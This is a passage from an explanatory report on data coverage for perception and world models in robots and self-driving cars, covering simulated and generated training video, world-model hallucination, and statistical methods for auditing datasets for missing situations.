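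The researchers credit their data for the 40-point lead over π0.5, but the model probably mattered more. They also trained a policy with the same design as the older π0 on their simulated data, and it succeeded in only 46.5% of trials. Most of the lead is therefore a gap between two policies trained on the same data. Better evidence for the data is that the policy with π0's design clearly beat the original π0, which was trained on real demonstrations.

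Simulation also has practical limits. The researchers simulated only rigid objects and simple mechanisms such as drawers, because cloth and other soft materials are hard to simulate. When a robot tried to open real doors, it succeeded in two of nine attempts, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

### Generated video

Engineers can have a neural network generate an image instead of calculating it from three-dimensional models. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) describes such a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The system starts with the layout of a recorded drive, including lane lines, traffic lights and a box for every vehicle and pedestrian, and draws it as the car's camera would see it. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, for example changing a clear evening to a snowy one. A video generator then fills in the layout to match the description, and another model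 adds the views from the car's other cameras.

The boxes from the original drive become the labels for the new video, so nobody has to annotate it. But if the generator leaves out a pedestrian, that pedestrian's box becomes a false label. A vision-language model discards videos with distorted shapes, vanishing objects and other visible flaws. It isn't instructed to compare the video with the boxes, so a convincing video with a pedestrian missing from the start could pass.

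Waymo has adapted Genie 3, a general video-based world model from Google DeepMind, to generate matching camera and lidar recordings. Engineers can change the weather, move other vehicles or replay a real drive along a different route. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo presumably has no real lidar scans of an elephant to compare with the generated ones, which makes their accuracy hard to check. The company describes the system mainly as a way to test its driving software and gives no figures on whether the scenes improve perception.

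### Does artificial data improve perception of real scenes?

In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that many experiments that seemed to show a benefit from generated driving video made an unfair comparison. Researchers usually trained one detector on generated video and then on real recordings, which took twice as much training as the detector they compared it with, which used only the real recordings. When Zeng and colleagues trained the real-only detector for equally long, the benefit disappeared.

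They then tried a different method, Dream4Drive, which edits real recordings. It places a 3D model of an object, such as a construction vehicle, at a chosen position in a real scene, and a video generator redraws the scene so the object blends in. The object's position is known exactly, and the rest of the street stays realistic. The table shows average precision on nuScenes. Panacea and SubjectDrive are earlier generators.

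| Training data | Normal training time | Double training time |
|---|---|---|
| 28,130 real samples | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| Real samples and Panacea video | Not given | 37.1 |
| Real samples and SubjectDrive video | Not given | 38.1 |
| Real samples and 420 edited ones | 36.1 | 38.7 |

At the normal training time, 420 edited samples raised the score by 1.6 points, a good gain for so little data. With double the training time, they added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Training for longer on the real data alone added 3.9 points. But the score is an average over ordinary traffic, so it is a poor measure of progress on rare objects.

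*M4World* (2026) tests whether generated video can help a detector find trucks carrying whole trees, which ordinary driving data hardly contain. The researchers adapted a video generator with a few clips of such trucks, used it to produce many more, and added these to the detector's training data. The detector then found substantially more of the real trucks and did about as well as before on ordinary traffic. However, the test set had only 99 boxes marking these trucks, and several may show the same truck in successive frames.

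The generator could vary the street, the angle and the surrounding traffic, but it still needed those few real clips to learn what a tree on a truck looks like. Importance weighting also needs such examples. A generator can instead draw on another source, such as web video or a library of three-dimensional models, but its output is then only as reliable as that source.

Results for lidar have been worse. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) reports that earlier detectors trained only on simulated laser points did far worse on real points. Further training on real data only brought them level with detectors that had never used simulation. The paper offers a better simulated dataset as a remedy.

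A small amount of real data can make simulated data much more useful. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) examines detectors that find hands and the objects they hold in video from a head-worn camera. On one kitchen video dataset, a detector trained only on synthetic images scored about 35 points lower than one trained on real images. Adding real images without labels cut the difference to 12 points, and adding a small number of labelled ones cut it to about one. The detector presumably learned from the real images which features of the synthetic ones to ignore.

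It is harder to judge whether generated scenes of dangerous situations are useful. Some generators create these scenes by maximising a score, such as how close two cars come. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review, warns that this can produce physically impossible scenes, or many versions of the same near miss. A company could therefore generate a million emergencies and still lack most of the kinds that really happen. The review found no standard way to measure how many rare situations such data cover or how realistic they are.

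### Waymo's account of its approach

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) presents simulation as one of several safeguards. The company favours simulations in which other road users react to the car. If the car brakes in a replayed recording, the vehicle behind still moves as it originally did and may drive straight through it. In a reactive simulation, that vehicle brakes too, so engineers can see how the situation would develop. Waymo also uses an AI "Critic" to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation, which automates the first step of the collection loop.

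Waymo calls its combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable. Lidar helps with gaps in training data because it can measure that something solid is 30 metres ahead even if no network recognises the object. This protection is incomplete because networks also interpret the lidar readings, and their training data may have the same gaps as the camera data.

A separate onboard system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block an unsafe one. This could stop a car from driving into a utility pole it has detected. It helps much less when the car fails to detect the pole, unless the checking system can detect it independently.

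All this is Waymo's description of its own product. The company supports it with its overall safety record, which doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes. In spring 2026, its cars entered a flooded road and the closed freeway lanes despite whatever checks they had at the time.

### Hallucinations inside a world model

A world model that generates training scenes or helps a robot plan can itself hallucinate. To find where this happens, Hansen and Wang assembled 65,600 recordings, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks that include walking, moving objects with a robot arm, navigating mazes and playing Atari games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

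The model has two main parts. A tokenizer compresses each frame into a short numerical code and can turn the code back into an image. A dynamics model predicts the next frame's code from an action and the codes of recent frames. It starts from random numbers and refines them into this code in several steps. To predict further ahead, the model feeds each prediction back in as if it were a real observation.

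Hansen and Wang found three kinds of hallucination and devised a warning signal for each. The signals need no labels or extra training, so a robot could calculate them as it works.

| Failure | Example | Warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the present | The model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data | How much a predicted code changes when the tokenizer turns it into an image and back |
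| Ignored action | The predicted video continues in much the same way whatever the robot does | How much the prediction shifts between refinement steps |
| Impossible future | The ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point | How much predictions from different random numbers disagree |

The first signal is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, the distance between the predicted code ẑ and the code produced by decoding and re-encoding it. This distance is small for familiar kinds of scenes and larger for garbled ones. Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene.

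On about 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, higher values of each signal went with worse predicted video. Each signal's rank correlation with video quality was about −0.80, where −1 would mean that the signal ranked the sequences perfectly.

Part of that correlation may come from how it was measured. Hansen and Wang judged each prediction by how much it improved on repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. The signals are divided by movement, so they also rise when little moves. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three signals scored 0.919 to 0.939 at identifying predictions no better than a repeated frame, while movement alone scored 0.927. The signals had a clearer advantage at identifying ignored actions, scoring 0.868 to 0.887 against 0.803 for movement.

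### Filling the world model's gaps

The training data were very uneven. Some Atari recordings had 1,000 frames and some robot-arm recordings only 25, so the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued the training without adding new data, but drew equally from every task. This improved predictions on the 200 familiar tasks by an average of 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared error per pixel.

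Longer training could explain some of this gain, as it did for generated driving video, but equal sampling evidently helped. Two of the runs had the same amount of extra training and differed only in how they sampled data for the dynamics model. Predictions improved by 0.42 decibels with the original sampling and by 0.88 with equal sampling.

For the ten unseen tasks, they collected 50 new recordings per task. In the targeted version, the world model predicted the results of many possible action sequences, and the system carried out the sequence with the highest warning signal, to gather data where the predictions were likely to be wrong. The table compares this with other ways of choosing actions. Prediction quality is the gain over repeating the last frame, and the task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a planner performed using the model. Acting at random, without any model, scored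 0.118.

| New recordings for each unseen task | Prediction quality (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| 50 without any action | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| 50 with random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| 50 targeted by the warning signal | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| 50 from an expert program | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| 50 from a person playing freely | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

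Targeted recordings brought the task score to about 90% of the level reached with expert or human data, without anyone having to demonstrate the task. Recordings of random actions greatly improved the predictions but lowered the task score below that of the model with no new data, so the choice of recordings matters. This may be because the planner starts its search from a policy that copies recorded actions, and random actions are a poor starting point.

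The smaller differences in task score may not be reliable, because each score comes from only three attempts per task. On the ten familiar tasks in the same experiment, training on the combined recordings gave a score of 0.308, while training on human play alone gave 0.384. If adding data can lower the score that much, a rise from 0.276 to 0.325 could also be partly luck.

### Is hallucination "inherently a data coverage issue"?

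Hansen and Wang conclude that missing training data causes hallucination, at least in world models. Their best evidence comes from measuring how accurately their tokenizer reproduced images. It scored 38.3 decibels on familiar tasks and 17.3 on unseen ones, where a higher score means a more accurate copy. Wan 2.1, a public tokenizer trained on vastly more video, scored about 36.5 on both. After training on recordings of the unseen tasks, Hansen and Wang's tokenizer scored 38.0 on them. Its design had not changed, so the missing data must have caused most of the failure.

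The tokenizer also accounted for most of the bad predictions on unseen tasks. Prediction quality stayed at −11.29 decibels when Hansen and Wang trained only the dynamics model on the random recordings, but rose to +2.66 decibels when they trained the tokenizer too. The dynamics model could not predict what would happen in a maze while the tokenizer misrepresented the walls.

Equal sampling made almost no difference to predictions on the unseen tasks, which scored −12.44 decibels without it and −12.52 with it. This fits the coverage explanation, because resampling cannot add examples that are missing from the dataset.

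Other results fit less well. The number of training frames for a task scored 0.534 at identifying failed predictions, barely better than chance. This is evidence against volume more than against coverage, since a long Atari game may show nearly the same screen a thousand times. But the distance from a sequence to the nearest training examples, a more direct measure of coverage, scored 0.731, well below movement alone. Either this distance is a poor measure of coverage or some failures have another cause.

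The experiments also varied the data much more than the model. All the main results come from one design with 350 million parameters, and Hansen and Wang acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. To show that coverage matters more than architecture, they would have to train several designs and sizes on the same data and compare how often each hallucinates. Their results support the narrower claim that missing data caused many of this model's hallucinations and that suitable recordings removed many of them.

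They also worked entirely in simulation, without the sensor noise and hidden objects that a real robot faces. A child behind a parked van may or may not step into the road, and no amount of training data would let a world model determine which will happen. More recordings could help the model estimate how often children step out, so that a planner slows down, but each video it generates still has to show one outcome or the other.

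## How is a dataset checked for the situations it lacks?

Hansen and Wang knew which tasks their world model had never learned from, because they had held back ten of them. A company with millions of road images has no such list and has to make one. Engineers first describe the conditions in which the car must work. They choose attributes such as weather and road type, tag each recording with its values, and count how many recordings have each value or combination of values. They also look for conditions in which the trained model does badly. The engineers use these gaps and weak spots to decide what to collect next.

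*SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as how fully a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in the operating domain, and adds that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical. In practice, auditors measure coverage against a list of situations that somebody wrote, so the most serious gap may be a situation missing from that list.

### Describing the operating domain

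ISO 34503 is an international standard for describing where and when an automated vehicle can drive. The description has three main groups of attributes (ISO, *Road Vehicles*, 2023).

| Group | Some of its attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types, lanes, signs, road edges, surfaces, junctions, temporary structures | A school zone, or a road with blurred lane markings |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, data connection | Rain of less than 2.5 mm an hour |
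| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | A cyclist |

The more generally a company describes the conditions its car can handle, the more the data have to cover. Under the standard, a general attribute includes every more specific attribute under it, so a company that writes only "rainfall" has included cloudbursts. If the car can handle only light rain, the company should state the limit of 2.5 mm an hour, and an auditor can then ignore heavier rain or count it separately.

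The standard also distinguishes the operating domain from the conditions where the car will drive, which may fall outside that domain. A car designed for light rain may still be caught in a cloudburst, and then needs a way to reach a safe stop. Some recordings from outside the domain are therefore useful too, because the software has to detect when the rain is too heavy.

ISO requires test scenarios to be compared with the domain description, and engineers can use the same description to audit training data. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of requirement for large automotive datasets. One covers the labelled objects, such as a minimum number of different traffic lights, and the other covers the surroundings, such as the distance driven in each country or at night. They also find that most work on driving datasets concentrates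 on size, sensors and benchmarks, and that little of it addresses how to show that a dataset is adequate for safety.

The situations a dataset should cover depend on the vehicle as well as the streets. According to *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), existing datasets cover only part of the urban operating domain of heavy trucks and trams. These vehicles differ from the cars that recorded most driving data in size and in where their sensors can be placed, so an audit of the same street data could find no gaps for a car but several for a tram.

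### Tagging the recordings

Some tags take almost no work to add, because the recording already includes the time and place. Others require a person, a simple rule about pixels or a trained model. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) used pixel rules and a detector to audit 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of real driving recordings. A language model suggested conditions in which a car might miss pedestrians, and Hüger kept those that were easy to tag. Hüger excluded pedestrian crossings because the available signals could not identify them reliably.

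Each tag had a weight based on how serious, common and hard to detect the danger was, and on how likely people were to trust the system too much. A frame's risk score was the sum of the weights of its tags. Hüger then selected the 200 frames with the highest scores for closer inspection.

| Condition | How Hüger tagged it | Weight | Share of all 1,000 frames | Share of the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
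| Night or low light | Low brightness and many dark pixels | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Pedestrian possibly hidden by a vehicle | Person and vehicle boxes close together or overlapping | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | Small person box | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
| Motion blur | Least sharp tenth of the frames | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Glare | Many bright pixels and high contrast | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
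| Dense crowd | Number of person boxes | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |

The clearest finding is that only two of the 1,000 frames were dark and three had glare, far too few to show how well a detector works at night or against a low sun. Hüger's procedure is to report the detector's results for these conditions anyway, with a statement that the evidence is weak. The 10% figure for blur is less informative because Hüger tagged the least sharp tenth of the frames as blurred.

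None of the three glare frames was among the 200 selected. Nearly 250 frames had a small pedestrian and so scored at least 0.15, which was enough to fill all 200 places ahead of any frame with glare alone. Hüger gave glare a low weight partly because it was rare in these frames, but in a search for gaps, rarity seems like a reason to give it a higher weight.

Hüger reports that the detector missed a pedestrian in a tagged condition in 98.5% of the selected frames, compared with 34.0% of 200 frames chosen at random. Most of this difference arises because, by definition, only tagged frames can count as misses. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a risk score of zero, so the miss rate in a random selection could hardly have been much above 37%. The detector apparently missed someone in nearly every tagged frame, regardless of its risk score.

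The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the selected frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). Both figures are probably so high because the detector was the smallest version of YOLOv8 and worked on resized images. The tags may explain this unexpected difference. Three of them come from the detector's own boxes, so a frame in which it overlooks everyone gets no tag for small, hidden or crowded pedestrians and looks harmless. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's faults. As in label audits, a detector trained on different data would be a safer choice, and people could check a random sample of untagged frames.

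Pixel rules also misclassify some frames. A brightly lit shopping street at midnight may not count as dark, so the 0.2% is the share of very dark frames, not necessarily of night-time ones. The time and place of each recording would show which frames were filmed at night.

### Counting combinations

A dataset can have plenty of cyclists and plenty of night driving but no cyclists at night. Combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, measures such gaps. Suppose an audit uses four attributes:

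- weather: clear, rain, snow or fog
- light: day, dusk or night
- road type: city street, country road or motorway
- other road user: car, lorry, motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 full combinations. To count the possible pairs, multiply the numbers of values for every two attributes and add the results: 12 + 12 + 20 + 9 + 15 + 15 = 83. The same method gives 36 + 60 + 60 + 45 = 201 triples. Coverage is the number of different combinations in the dataset divided by the number possible:

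coverage = combinations present / combinations possible

A dataset with 70 of the 83 pairs therefore has a pair coverage of 70 / 83 = 84%.

Checking pairs is popular because relatively few images can cover them all. An image that shows one value of each attribute contains six pairs, so in principle a few dozen well-chosen images could include all 83. Covering every triple takes at least 60 images, and covering every full combination takes 180. When a pair is missing, every larger combination that contains it is missing too, so a dataset without any cyclists in snow also lacks six triples and nine full combinations.

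Even a dataset with all 83 pairs may lack a dangerous combination of three. It could include cars on rainy nights, cyclists on rainy days and cyclists on dry nights, but no cyclist on a rainy night. That combination is dangerous because headlights reflect off the wet road and a dark figure is easy to miss.

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that software testers often stop at small combinations because one or two input values cause most failures in ordinary software, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. Coverage falls quickly as combinations get larger. In the paper, tests that engineers at the train maker Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand covered 78.6% of pairs on average, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations. The paper also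 gives an example of recordings for a small autonomous vehicle that include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine.

A single test is enough to reveal an ordinary software bug if it includes the combination that triggers it, but a neural network learns little from a single image. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how often each combination occurs in a dataset. In their pilot study, which used older types of machine learning on one dataset, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. A low count is a reason to test the model on that combination, but it doesn't predict how badly the model will do.

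### Comparing the training data with the place of use

The list of possible combinations may include many that hardly matter in a particular city. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure that compares two datasets directly. If T is the set of combinations in recordings from the place of use and S is the set in the training data, the measure is

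difference = combinations in T but not in S / combinations in T

If recordings from a new city contain 75 pairs and nine of those are absent from the training data, the difference is 9 / 75 = 12%.

This measure can reveal gaps even in a large dataset. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, describes two collections of satellite images for recognising aircraft. A model trained on the larger collection (21,151 images) lost accuracy when tested on the smaller one (10,849 images), but a model trained on the smaller collection had no such loss on the larger. According to the researchers, this result could have been predicted from the difference in coverage.

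The measure did less well in a more detailed test. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes. The first three were the digit, whether it had a closed loop, and how much of the image was ink. For the fourth, they used a second network to compress each image into a few numbers and recorded which region of that compressed space the image fell in.

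At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the images whose pairs all occurred in the training data, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair. A new pair was therefore a useful sign that an image would be hard to recognise. But at 90 degrees, the network recognised only 21% of the images without a new pair, so it often failed even when the training data contained every pair in the image.

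The overall percentage of missing pairs was also a poor warning. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of pairs missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10%. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs that did not occur among the rotated digits, rose steadily from 4% to 28%. Cody and colleagues base their claim that coverage and error are linked on this reverse measure, but an auditor looking for missing data would not normally use it.

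Early experiments without the fourth attribute, rotation, showed no link between coverage and error. Rotating an image doesn't change which digit it shows and hardly affects its loops or ink, so the other three attributes revealed little about gaps in rotation. Counting images can't reveal a gap in an attribute that nobody tagged, so an audit of road images by weather, light and road type could miss a problem caused by mounting the camera at a new height.

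### Finding the most general gaps

When a dataset has many attributes, a complete list of missing combinations is too long to be useful. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) shortens the list by reporting only the most general gaps. It calls a pattern uncovered if it matches fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

One of their worked examples has three yes/no attributes, which could be whether an image shows night, rain and a cyclist. A pattern specifies yes (1), no (0) or either (X) for each attribute, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. The dataset has five images:

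| Image | Night | Rain | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each pattern needs at least one matching image. No images match 1XX, which means any night image, so none match the eight more specific patterns it covers, such as 11X (a rainy night) and 101 (a cyclist on a dry night). The method reports only 1XX because the other eight gaps follow from it.

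If the minimum is two images, 15 of the 27 patterns are uncovered, but the report still lists only four: night, rain with a cyclist, rain without a cyclist, and dry weather without a cyclist. Rain as a whole is not listed because two images show it.

To find these gaps, a program can start from the pattern that matches everything and specify one more attribute at a time. When a pattern falls below the minimum, the program can skip all the more specific patterns under it, because they cannot have more matches. This saves a lot of work, but the number of general gaps can still grow exponentially with the number of attributes. In 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand gaps when they required at least 50 examples of each pattern. Only one of these gaps involved a single attribute and fewer than forty involved two, so they suggest filling the broad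 gaps first.

Researchers tested the effect of a gap in training data using records of 6,889 people in the American criminal justice system. A program trained on these records to predict who had reoffended was 76% accurate overall. When the researchers removed all Hispanic women from the training data, its accuracy on that group was below 50%. Accuracy on the group improved as they put up to 80 of the women back, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout.

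They take about 30 examples as a rule-of-thumb minimum and consider this result consistent with it. The evidence is weak because the test group had only 20 women, so one person changed the accuracy by five points. Image networks may need more examples, since the detector that Wu and colleagues taught to ignore horses kept improving up to about 200 pictures. For video, an auditor should count separate encounters instead of frames, because 30 frames from three seconds of driving may all show the same cyclist.

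A person also has to remove combinations that cannot occur, and this step can introduce new gaps. For example, an expert might delete pedestrians on motorways because the law forbids them, even though drivers sometimes get out of their cars after a breakdown. A car trained without such scenes could hit one of these drivers.

### Distance from the training examples

Some checks need no list of attributes. They measure the distance between an image's features (the network's internal description of it) and those of the nearest training images. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that does much the same for single objects. A large distance suggests that the training data lack that kind of image, even if nobody thought to name it.

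Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether this distance could predict when a detector would miss people. They rejected an image when its distance to the fifth-nearest training image exceeded a threshold meant to reject only 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. They also used examples of the detector's successes and failures to train a monitor that compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network.

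| Images the detector handles | People found in ordinary photographs | People found in unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.3% | Not given |
| Those accepted by the distance check | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Those accepted by the trained monitor | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The distance check made almost no difference in ordinary photographs. These images came from the same collection as the training images, so few can have been unusual. The detector presumably missed many people because they were small or partly hidden in otherwise familiar scenes. In the unfamiliar images, which included cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, the distance check did nearly as well as the monitor.

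The distance may therefore help an auditor who is looking for missing situations to find unusual images. But a short distance does not mean that the detector will work, and an engineer deciding when a car should slow down needs to predict failures.

The features used in a distance check can also leave out differences that matter. The network that Li and colleagues trained hardly distinguished dogs from cats, so a distance check based on it would find few gaps around dogs. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses a related measure, the density of training examples around a new image. This measure clearly separated most unusual driving datasets from the training data, but some images with simulated fog overlapped with the familiar ones. The paper describes light fog as only slightly different from the training data, which is reasonable as long as the detector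 still works in it.

Small objects are a bigger problem. In another experiment, the researchers added white rectangles to images, and the method did not reliably detect rectangles smaller than about 0.7% of the image. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall and 40 wide covers only 0.2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame. A check on the whole image could easily miss a person in an unusual costume but flag an unusual sky. Comparing features for each object would help, but only for objects that the detector has already drawn a box around.

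### Searching for groups with high error

Another approach uses the model's mistakes to find error slices. An error slice is a group of examples that share a recognisable feature and on which the model does worse than average by more than a set margin. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that the search needs labelled examples the model has not trained on, because a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly and its few errors there reveal little about new situations.

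Older methods grouped images with similar features and left people to work out what the images in each group had in common. *HiBug2* (2025) instead generates attributes for the task and searches for combinations of them with many errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, uses whole descriptions because a list of tags cannot easily express a relation such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

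The method starts with a language model, which suggests descriptions of difficult cases, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also describes parts of real images, and the language model turns recurring details into further descriptions. The vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. A program keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as the score rises, which helps remove descriptions that the models have hallucinated or matched to the wrong objects.

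For example, the method confirmed that detectors had trouble with dumpsters that look like trucks. It rejected the hypothesis that detectors had trouble with very distant cars, because the errors followed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to tell whether detectors had trouble with them.

For a test, three researchers defined 21 groups of detection errors in more than 12,000 images, and annotators marked which objects belonged to each. On average, 73% of the ten objects GH-ESD ranked highest for each group belonged to that group, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD did better on groups of misses (79%) than on groups of false detections (64%). Descriptions from the language model's general knowledge alone scored 62%, and those drawn from the images alone scored 21%, so an experienced engineer might have written most of the useful descriptions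 in advance.

The test is easier than a real audit because the researchers replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined groups. This removed the scattered errors that would normally make a pattern harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues also used one of the groups to improve a detector. They trained it further on pictures of bicycles, giving extra weight to those in which a person partly hid the bicycle. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after further training without the extra weight. The pictures were already in the training collection, so a weak group doesn't always mean that data are missing. It makes sense to try a different weighting before recording new data.

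Results from small groups need particular caution. Users of *VISLIX* (2025), an interactive tool for this kind of search, examined 13 weak groups in a car detector, including one at airports, where it mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars. One user then searched for cars in snow and found a group in which 38% of the detector's boxes were correct and it detected 27% of the cars. The group had five false boxes and eight missed cars, which implies that the detector found three of 11 cars. The user had also adjusted the group's boundary to include those errors. The result justifies collecting more snowy images, but it is weak evidence that the detector fails in snow.

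All these searches depend on the test images. If a company has no test images with snow, the searches can't find any errors its detector makes in snow. Of these checks, only counting the test images by condition would reveal that snow is missing, and only if snow is one of the conditions counted.

### Events that unfold over time

Most of these checks examine each image separately, so they don't capture how events unfold. ISO points out that a scenario includes events and triggers that a description of the operating domain lacks.

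*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents each traffic scene as a network of road users and the relations between them, and counts how often particular arrangements occur. The researchers compared Argoverse, a dataset of real driving, with scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. An arrangement of four road users at an intersection, with a vehicle moving out of the lane in front of another, occurred in 8.2% of the Argoverse scenes but only 0.3% of the CARLA scenes. One vehicle following another was more common in CARLA, at 42.3% compared with 31.8% in Argoverse.

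Such a difference could remain even if the two datasets had the same mix of weather, light and road users. A car trained on the simulated scenes would have few examples of the vehicle ahead moving aside to reveal a stationary one. But the percentages cover only arrangements that the researchers had defined. They would not show a lack of pedestrians who turn back halfway across a road unless the researchers had listed that movement.

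### Choosing what to collect

One new recording can fill several gaps. A recording of a cyclist on a snowy night provides examples of cyclists in snow, cyclists at night and snow at night. Asudeh and colleagues prove that finding the smallest possible set of additions is computationally hard. Their practical method repeatedly picks the combination that fills the most remaining gaps. For the criminal justice records, five kinds of new record would have filled all the realistic gaps involving one or two attributes.

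Abbaspour and colleagues describe planning car routes to cover as many required conditions as possible in as few kilometres as possible. The same recordings may also be useful for more than one type of vehicle. *Towards Safer Cities* recommends starting with scenarios relevant to both trucks and trams, whose operating domains partly overlap.

Filling the gaps with as few recordings as possible can create a misleading pattern in the data. If all the new cyclists at night also ride through snow, the pair counts improve, but snow now helps to predict a cyclist in the dark. A network could learn that shortcut, much as the robot arm learned to choose a bag by the camera's position, and then miss cyclists on dry nights. Engineers can reduce the risk by recording cyclists at night in several kinds of weather, and snowy nights without cyclists, even though some of those recordings fill no gap on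 the list.

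## How can anyone tell when coverage is sufficient?

A dataset with all 83 pairs of weather, light, road type and road user can still have a gap in something nobody tagged, such as clothing. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. An auditor can add clothing to the tags once somebody notices the problem, but other omissions may remain.

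*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that nobody can anticipate every rare case in an open environment, especially when a case is rare because of a pattern of pixels that has no name. Statistics can help by estimating how much is missing without identifying the missing cases.

### Many rare surprises

Fixing gaps one at a time works well only if there are not too many. Koopman illustrated this with two imaginary cases in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The company tests its cars for a billion miles, meets about 1,000 surprises and fixes every type it finds.

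| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Types met during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises afterwards | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 types of rare events, a thousand repairs make the cars only about 1% safer. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they matter.

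Koopman made up these numbers, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail" when he applied the idea to real roads. The example assumes that each repair removes exactly one type of surprise. Training can do better, as when robots that had learned in 32 places coped with new places. If each repair also removed 49 related types, the thousand repairs would eliminate half of the 100,000 types and double the distance between surprises to two million miles. But a repair can also fail. Koopman cites a Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

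Simulation can still leave out rare events. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical company that simulates ten billion miles using recordings from 100 million miles of real driving. An event that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. The company could simulate a missing event thousands of times, but only if someone thought to include it.

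Koopman's definition of an edge case is less helpful. He uses the term for anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that any mistake by a car without an equipment defect shows that it met one. This makes training data the cause of every such mistake by definition, including the mistake of the Waymo car that detected a flood and drove on. One advantage of his definition is that it doesn't depend on what people consider unusual, so an ordinary winter coat is an edge case for a car trained only in summer.

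Companies deal with many of the remaining surprises by letting the car request help from a remote assistant. The car can then get help with a situation it never trained on, provided it recognises the situation as unfamiliar. But if its detector labels a camel as a cow with high confidence, nothing prompts the car to request help. Koopman adds that a power cut could make many cars request help at once, when there may be too few assistants to respond. Koopman (2026) extends the argument to physical AI in general, saying that it is not feasible to train it on enough edge cases.

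### Estimating the share of unseen types

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample:

chance that the next scene is of a new type ≈ types seen once / scenes sampled

If 150 of 10,000 scenes are of a type seen only once, the chance is about 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%.

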